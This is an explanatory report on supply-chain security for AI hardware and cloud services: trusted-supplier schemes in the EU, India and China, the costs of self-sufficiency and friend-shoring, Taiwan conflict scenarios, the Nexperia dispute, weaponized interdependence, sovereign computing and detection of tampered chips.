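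The proposal could cover AI data centres, but it wouldn't immediately ban anything in them. Its 18 sectors come from NIS2, an existing cybersecurity directive that includes cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services. The draft lists the key assets in telecom networks and bans high-risk suppliers from them, but the Commission would have to identify the key assets in data centres and adopt a separate measure before a ban could apply there. A ban would probably matter most to a cloud company that wanted Huawei's AI servers. A company that runs a data centre only for its own use does not count as a data-centre provider, but the rules could still cover it if it works in another listed sector, such as energy.

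### India's trusted sources

Since June 2021, licensed telecom operators in India may connect new equipment to their networks only if the government has approved it as a "trusted product" and its supplier as a "trusted source". The government adopted this system in December 2020, six months after a deadly clash with Chinese troops on the border.

An operator that wants to buy a router, for example, enters the product and its manufacturer on a government website. The manufacturer supplies details of its ownership and where the important components come from. The office of the National Cyber Security Coordinator examines the information, and a committee led by the deputy national security adviser decides. The committee includes officials from several ministries, two industry representatives and an independent expert. The check covers components as well as the brand, so a European manufacturer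 can have trouble getting approval because of a Chinese part.

Operators did not have to remove equipment they already had, which made the change much cheaper than meeting the EU's proposed 36-month deadline for removal. India also avoided a formal ban on China, but its operators built their 5G networks without Huawei and ZTE. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government be more explicit by prohibiting equipment from countries it names.

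India's government doesn't publish a scoring method or detailed reasons for its decisions. A rejected manufacturer can go to court, but it has little to argue against, especially when the government cites national security. The system applies only to telecom operators, so an Indian cloud company that buys AI servers for an ordinary data centre doesn't need this approval.

### China's product and company lists

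Chinese government bodies buy many computer products from approved lists. In December 2023 two state testing centres published the first list of processors, operating systems and databases that they had found "secure and reliable". All the products were Chinese. Applicants must submit design documents and source code, and the assessment depends heavily on how much of the design and production takes place in China, so Intel would be unlikely to pass however secure its processors were. The approvals last three years, so the first ones expire at the end of December 2026 unless the centres renew them.

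AI chips face a more direct restriction. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The officials did not publish this guidance, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly they are applying it in 2026. Because of the guidance, a supplier with a US licence to sell H100s in China may no longer find a buyer there.

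The Ministry of Commerce has also kept an unreliable entity list since 2020. It can list a foreign company for endangering China's security or development interests, or for cutting off a Chinese company in breach of normal market practice. The ministry may then bar the company from trade and investment in China. In October 2025 it listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and had found foreign components in Huawei's AI processors. A company can apply for removal if it corrects its behaviour, which may be difficult for a supplier that stopped its sales because US law required it to. China suspended its measures against some listed American companies for a year under the trade truce of November 2025.

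According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), the ministry put 20 Japanese organisations on a separate export control list in February 2026, saying they had directly helped to strengthen Japan's armed forces. Chinese companies may not sell them dual-use goods, and foreign companies may not supply them with dual-use goods of Chinese origin. The ministry added another 20 organisations in June (CIRS, *MOFCOM Adds 20 Japanese Entities to Export Control List, Halting Dual-Use Exports*, 2026). These powers come from a law of October 2020, which extended China's security controls from goods related to weapons of mass destruction to conventional weapons, and added rules on re-export and a power to retaliate (METI, 2026).

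### Which criteria can be tested

Technical evidence is the easiest to test, because one laboratory can repeat another's work. Britain had a centre for examining Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the company's software. British officials blamed poor engineering, not sabotage by the Chinese state. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks the following year anyway, largely because new US sanctions would force the company to use chips that Britain could not vouch for. Inspectors can find flaws in a current product, but they can't determine what a future update will contain or whether the supplier will keep delivering.

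In 2023 China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory from the American company Micron, citing serious security problems. It released no technical details, so outsiders could not check the claim.

The laws of a supplier's home country are public, and lawyers can compare them. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the EU has a factual basis for concern about Chinese suppliers. But the law doesn't show how likely the Chinese government is to use a particular company against the EU. Judging suppliers by their home country's laws also raises questions about the United States, whose courts can order American cloud providers to hand over data stored in Europe. If the EU applied its draft criteria evenly, it would also have to examine American law and explain why it trusts the United States more.

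Membership of an alliance or export control regime takes minutes to verify but gives little information about a particular sale. South Korea belonged to all four regimes both when Japan removed it from Group A and when Japan restored it, so membership explains neither decision. How well a country enforces its export controls would be a better criterion. A government could measure this by counting inspections, refused licences and prosecutions, and publish the results so that a downgraded country could dispute them.

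## The security case for and against relying on allied suppliers

A government that trusts a country as a supplier still has to decide how much to depend on it. It could, for example, buy all its AI chips from American designers or run its tax office on an American cloud service. Supporters of such reliance expect buying from allies to be safer than buying from rivals and cheaper than producing everything at home. Critics reply that allied factories can be in dangerous places, alliances change, and a friendly company may still need Chinese parts.

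### Whether allies cut off supply

One argument for relying on allied suppliers is that governments sometimes stop exports to force a concession, and allies have less reason to do this to each other because they share markets, intelligence and military bases. If this is right, a country that buys from allies should suffer fewer deliberate interruptions to its supply.

Governments do use exports to put pressure on other countries. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how China has used export controls on critical minerals to seek concessions from the United States and to punish other countries.

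Allies sometimes restrict each other's access to goods and technology, which weakens the security case for relying on them. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, and in June 2026 the United States cut off allied users' access to two Anthropic models. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) reports that tariffs and investment restrictions increasingly affect traditional partners such as the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

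These interruptions were milder than an embargo. Japan went on granting licences, and Anthropic restored its public model after 19 days. But a government can reverse its policy in a day, and new fabs take years to build. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona fab more than four years after announcing it, which is longer than a US presidential term. The Atlantic Council argues that partners will commit to Pax Silica only if they see value in it beyond the next three years. A country that buys from allies has less to fear from deliberate coercion, but it still needs a plan for a change of government in an allied country.

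### What self-sufficiency and friend-shoring would cost

The economic case for relying on allies rests on the huge fixed costs of chipmaking. If each country specialises in a few steps, it can spread those costs over orders from around the world. Duplicating every step at home would therefore cost far more than buying from allies, as long as allied supplies are secure enough.

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They estimated that building a complete supply chain in each major region to meet its own 2019 chip consumption would have required $0.9–1.2 trillion of extra upfront investment and $45–125 billion a year afterwards, and would have raised chip prices by 35 to 65 percent.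 Covering all US consumption would have taken more than $400 billion in government incentives and over $1 trillion in total across ten years.

The association's members sell chips worldwide and wanted a smaller subsidy programme of $50 billion, so they had an interest in making full self-sufficiency look unattractive. The amounts also look less prohibitive now that TSMC alone plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. But the Arizona fabs need Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials, and full self-sufficiency would mean replacing those too.

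Friend-shoring, or moving trade to friendly countries, is a cheaper alternative. In *Economic Costs of Friend-Shoring*, Javorcik, Kitzmüller and colleagues (2023) grouped countries into blocs by their votes at the United Nations in March 2022 on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They modeled a 20 percent increase in the cost of trade between the blocs in every industry and calculated how companies and consumers would switch suppliers. Their model lets workers change industries but not countries, and it doesn't allow companies to form new trade links.

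*The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) used an International Monetary Fund model to estimate what would happen if China and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cut their economic integration to its 2000 level.

| Estimate | Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues | Every region self-sufficient in chips | $0.9–1.2 trillion at the start, then $45–125 billion a year |
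| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Production moves home across the economy | 4.5% of world GDP in the long term |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Trade moves to friendly countries | Up to 1.8% of world GDP in the long term |
| Javorcik and colleagues | 20% higher trade costs between blocs | 0.1–4.7% of GDP in most countries |

These figures cover whole economies, except for the chip estimate, so a government that friend-shored only its AI hardware would lose much less. *The Price of De-Risking* also finds that if rivals stopped trading semiconductors with each other, the losses would fall mostly on China, whereas in several other industries both sides would lose heavily. This favours a narrow policy for chips over a general retreat from trade with China.

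Countries outside the blocs can't count on economic gains. Javorcik and colleagues find that non-aligned countries might gain up to 0.8 percent of GDP. But the World Economic Forum estimates that, in its most extreme scenario, countries outside the major blocs could lose 10.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for the world as a whole. Its model gives more weight to finance, and poorer countries depend on foreign capital. A country like Malaysia could win orders for server assembly and still be worse off if investors withdrew.

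Funding factories also doesn't produce raw materials. *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network* (2026) simulates how links between companies would change and finds 676 products that a group of countries in the Americas could not replace if they brought production home, including 119 from mining.

### When friendly producers share a danger zone

Buying only from allies can leave a country more exposed to a single disaster, because their best chipmakers are close together in East Asia.

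Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would cut world output by about $10.6 trillion in its first year.

| First-year loss of GDP | War | Blockade | Higher tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | No figure given |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The economists add up three kinds of damage:

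- **Missing chips.** Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62 percent of its most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31 percent of less advanced ones. The model assumes that production falls as much as chip supply, because a car that lacks one cheap chip can't leave the factory.
- **Lost trade.** In a war, trade between the United States and China stops completely, US allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and fighting disrupts ports across the region.
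- **Financial panic.** The model uses a shock to the markets about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Some assumptions make the estimated losses too high. The model assumes the war and the blockade last a full year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner. Companies could also draw on stockpiles. But the model leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral exports and an especially deep crash in AI shares, which makes the estimates too low. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15 percent of its GDP.

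The 40 percent loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other wars. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a warning from the research firm Rhodium Group that crucial data on chip supply chains are not public. The estimates are best read as a rough guide to the scale of the damage.

Partners may see the risk differently from Washington. In the war scenario, South Korea loses 23 percent of its GDP, Japan 14.7 percent and the European Union 10.9 percent, all well above the American loss. This gives them a strong interest in having their own stocks and factories, even if the United States considers its own supply secure.

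A rough calculation shows when self-sufficiency would be worth its price as insurance. If $10.6 trillion is 9.6 percent of world GDP, the 5.3 percent loss from a blockade comes to about $5.85 trillion. Spreading $1 trillion of initial investment over ten years and adding $85 billion of yearly costs, the middle of the range that Varas and colleagues give, makes $185 billion a year. The yearly chance of a blockade at which the two are equal is

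**$185 billion ÷ $5,850 billion ≈ 3.2 percent**

This calculation favors self-sufficiency, because it assumes a year-long blockade, chip consumption at its 2019 level, and complete protection from the loss. General friend-shoring is much harder to justify. It would cost 1.8 percent of GDP a year, so the yearly risk of a blockade would have to be at least 34 percent (1.8 ÷ 5.3) for it to break even. It also might not help, since a company that moves orders from China to Taiwan becomes more dependent on Taiwan. Building extra capacity outside Taiwan for the most important chips is easier to justify than either policy.

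### Whether mutual dependence deters an attack

Some people argue that the concentration of chip production in Taiwan makes war less likely, because an attack would destroy chips and trade that China needs, and Chinese leaders would take this into account. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which reports an earlier Bloomberg estimate, concludes that war would cost everyone so much that the incentive to avoid a crisis is strong.

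The newer figures support the premise about costs, since a blockade would hurt China nearly three times as much as the United States relative to GDP. It is less certain that these costs would deter China. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main customer for its gas. Bloomberg Economics thinks China might attack despite the risks if its leaders believed Taiwan was about to make its separation permanent.

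Taiwan also has a dilemma, because each advanced fab that TSMC opens in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose in an attack on Taiwan, and perhaps also its reasons to defend the island. The new fabs give American buyers some protection if Taiwanese supply is cut off, but a Taiwanese government may reasonably want to keep the newest processes at home.

### The Nexperia dispute

A company in an allied country can have a Chinese owner, or depend on China for materials or a single stage of production. If the Chinese government can stop that stage, customers' supply is at risk even though they buy from a friendly country. The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how this can happen.

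Nexperia ships more than 110 billion simple chips a year for products such as cars. It produced wafers in Europe and sent them to China for assembly, testing and packaging, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that about 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan. Nexperia's owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024.

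On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. The next day, the Dutch economy minister took temporary control of Nexperia under a Cold War law, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese operations.

Manufacturers in Germany and Central Europe ran short of chips within days (SOAS China Institute, *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain*, 2025). Some tried to buy wafers directly from Nexperia's Hamburg fab and have another company package them. Others tested substitute chips, which normally takes months. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might close. China eased the ban on 1 November, after a trade truce between Trump and Xi, but carmakers did not find a workable solution until January 2026, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis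 Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026).

The two sides disagree about who caused the crisis. Nexperia (2026) accuses the managers of its Chinese units of refusing wafers and payments and ignoring lawful instructions. China Daily reports that the Chinese foreign ministry blames improper Dutch interference. In February 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered an investigation after finding valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly run.

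The American role is also disputed. Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the US list if it removed its Chinese chief executive. The Dutch government denies that it acted because of American pressure. *When the chips are down*, from the European think tank ECFR, warned that the intervention could cause the result the government wanted to prevent.

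Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, equal to 58 percent of its annual revenue (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). Its revenue fell by only about 1 percent. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is to depend on a supplier, because a cut-off can threaten customers' factories while barely changing the supplier's annual sales.

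Each half of the company has since worked to replace the other. The Dutch side has invested in its own plants and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese side says it began mass production on its own larger wafers within 11 months, a Chinese state newspaper reports (Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others (Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Its interim chief executive still thinks a reunion is possible, but says the Dutch business has gained customers who want a supply chain independent of China.

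Nexperia has a Chinese owner, unlike TSMC or ASML, but even companies without one often need Chinese inputs. ITIF's *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China* (2026) finds this among multinationals that have moved production to the United States, and the Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least another decade. An AI server also needs cheap power transistors like those Nexperia makes. A buyer therefore has to know where each stage of production takes place, not only where the supplier has its headquarters.

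### Whether shared controls are harder to evade

Allies that rely on each other can also restrict exports together. A Chinese buyer that can't get a product in one country will look for a seller in a country with looser rules. If every producing country applies the same restriction, no such seller exists, so shared controls should work better than American controls alone.

The evidence broadly supports the view that export controls work better when allied suppliers cooperate. The Netherlands supports the restriction on EUV lithography machines, and ASML has never delivered one to China. The United States imposed its AI chip controls alone, and large numbers of chips appear to have reached China through third countries. This comparison exaggerates the effect of cooperation, though, because an AI chip that fits in a bag is much easier to smuggle than an EUV machine that fills a room and needs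 ASML's engineers.

Shared controls would also have to cover remote access, so countries that host data centres would have to join. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* mentions a Shanghai start-up that gained access to Nvidia Blackwell systems through an arrangement in Indonesia.

Partners will also join only if the United States keeps to the rules itself. Tan points out that it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China after the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan had given up business for joint security. In the truce of autumn 2025, the United States also suspended the ownership rule that had covered Nexperia, in return for a pause in China's rare-earth controls. From a Dutch point of view, it had traded away its own rule after that rule helped set off a crisis in Europe. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns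 that using export controls in trade deals can damage the controls' credibility.

Tan proposes that if China cut off one ally, all of them would restrict exports to it of goods that it can't easily replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. The United States and the EU together buy over 30 percent of China's exports, so the threat would be serious if they carried it out. But the countries that trade most with China would bear most of the cost. EU governments have reportedly dropped a plan to name high-risk countries because they feared Chinese retaliation, which makes a promise of automatic retaliation hard to believe.

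### Weaponized interdependence

Dependence on an ally can give that ally power even when neither side intends it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this by treating the world economy as a set of networks, each made up of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. New users tend to join where others already are, and large providers have lower costs, so a few nodes become hubs with far more ties than the rest. Businesses create these hubs for profit, and governments later find they can use them.

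A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders.

Their two main cases show why institutions matter. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT, the main messaging system between banks, and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut off other countries.

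The same analysis applies to AI:

| Hub | What the US government could learn | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Who buys them and where they go, from licence applications and company reports | New deliveries, spare parts and technical support |
| Cloud services | Customer records and stored data, with a court order | The service, including access to the customer's own files |
| Frontier models | Users' accounts and questions, if the developer keeps them and the law allows it | Access to the model |

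The cloud is the most sensitive of these for a foreign ministry or hospital, because it may hold the data and the programs needed to use it. A customer can reduce the risk by keeping backups at home and encrypting data with keys that the provider never sees. Encryption protects stored files well, but a processor has to decrypt most data before working on it.

Older theories of trade give more reason for optimism. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that networks have several hubs and that dependence tends to be mutual, which discourages anyone from abusing it. The truce of 2025 partly supports this view, since the United States and China each had something the other needed and both made concessions. But few countries control a hub. The Netherlands can use ASML's machines as leverage, while Portugal and the Philippines have nothing comparable.

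Farrell and Newman also exclude goods that buyers can get from many sellers who don't rely on a common network. A government can't do much harm by withholding server cases, for example. A partner that wants to reduce its exposure should therefore start with the few products and services it couldn't replace, even if it spends more on others.

### Arguments for sovereign computing

Sovereign computing means AI hardware, cloud services or models that a country can keep using without another government's permission. Its European supporters often cite what happened at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A month later, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under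 oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data.

The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the United States divides countries into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who may only buy it. In a disruption, allies would be supplied first. The institute placed the EU in a secondary position before the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but the declaration does not guarantee any signatory priority in supply.

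Asian governments also have reasons not to rely entirely on allied suppliers. Japan and South Korea want models that work well in their own languages, and a war nearby could cut undersea cables. India wants cheap computing power for its start-ups and doesn't want foreign companies to own all the infrastructure. The Diffusion Rule's planned cap on India's chip imports gave it another reason.

The usual argument for relying on allies is that full independence costs too much. Bean argues that no country, not even the United States, can build the AI supply chain alone, and warns of a "digital sovereignty trap". Europe's experience supports his argument. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to double its share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030, but Intel cancelled its planned German plant despite a subsidy package of more than €10 billion.

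Performance also matters. If a domestic AI chip draws as much power as an American one but does half the work, a data centre would need twice as many chips and twice the electricity for the same job. A ministry might accept that for a small confidential system, but a company training models to compete with American ones could not.

Most "sovereign" projects therefore use American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies. The European Commission has planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, but European companies do not make such chips in quantity. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each gigafactory would need 200 megawatts, a fifth as much power as the first stage of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

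These projects still provide some protection. If a government owns the data centre and runs an open-weight model there, no foreign company can switch the service off or easily read users' questions, even if the United States refuses to sell the country newer chips. This partial independence doesn't give the country the best model available, but it costs far less than a national chip industry and covers the services a state needs most in an emergency.

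### Detecting tampered hardware

Supporters of allied suppliers also expect allied hardware to be safer because it should be less likely to contain hidden functions. Adding one requires access to a chip's design, production, delivery or software updates, and allied companies have less motive to allow such access and more to lose if a customer finds out.

Buying from a trusted country may be a sensible first filter, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine is secure. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. The company sold weakened machines to many governments, including some American allies. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality helped the scheme work.

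Inspectors can check a finished chip against its design. In 2023, researchers from Bochum in Germany removed the layers of four chips, photographed them under an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files containing 40 deliberate differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process. The H100 is made on a process several generations newer and has far smaller features and billions more transistors.

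This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If someone has altered one chip in every thousand and the buyer takes apart 50, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

**1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent**

Sampling works much better if the attacker has changed every chip. Even then, the inspector needs the original design, which companies rarely share, and can't detect a hidden function that the designer put there.

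Trusted-foundry schemes control who handles a chip during production. The US Defense Department began one in 2004 with IBM's factories and later accredited other suppliers. The scheme made it harder to alter chips secretly, but the department's orders were too small to pay for the newest processes. In 2015 IBM sold its factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes. A small group of trusted factories can therefore supply chips for missiles and radios more easily than leading AI chips.

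Attestation lets a customer check a chip's identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the processor, which uses it to sign a report on its firmware. The customer checks the signature and compares the report with approved versions. This can expose a counterfeit chip or altered firmware, but the customer still has to trust the manufacturer, which created both the key and the approved versions. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine.

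The dispute between China and Nvidia shows how hard it is to prove that a chip is safe. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that tracking and remote-shutdown technology was ready, but it published no evidence from a chip itself.

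Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and that such features would help hackers. It compared these features to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the police. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in that chip. The comparison is a good argument against adding a back door, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia's chips have none.

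China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, because it wanted customers for its own chips. But the concern had some basis. The Chip Security Act would require only location checks, but a foreign buyer can't be sure that Congress will never ask for more. Nvidia could reassure customers, including allied ones, by letting independent laboratories examine its designs and firmware, but it would have to reveal trade secrets, and each update would need another check.

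### Short crises, long conflicts and commercial pressure

In a crisis lasting a few weeks, relying on allies works well for hardware that buyers have already installed. An ally is less likely to have caused the crisis and may be willing to share stocks. The danger is in services that can stop at once and parts that factories hold in small quantities. Nexperia's customers ran short within days, and Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. Governments can prepare fairly cheaply by stocking simple components, having substitutes tested in advance, and keeping a local copy of a usable AI model.

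A long conflict in East Asia would reverse much of the case for specialisation. Mutual dependence would have failed to prevent the fighting, and even countries on friendly terms with Taiwan or South Korea could not get chips from them if their ports were closed. Factories in America or Europe would help only if they could also package the chips and obtain minerals without China. Allies would find it easier to agree on shared controls, because most trade with China would have stopped anyway. Countries far from the fighting would still compete for the remaining chips, and the United States could put its own army and companies first.

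The economic argument for specialisation is strongest when the risk is ordinary commercial pressure, such as high prices, slow deliveries and tariff threats, because complete self-sufficiency would make every chip more expensive just to avoid occasional bad terms. But allied companies also raise prices when they can, and an allied government may use a customer's dependence in trade talks. A second supplier or a modest domestic alternative gives the customer bargaining power, even if it never replaces the American product.
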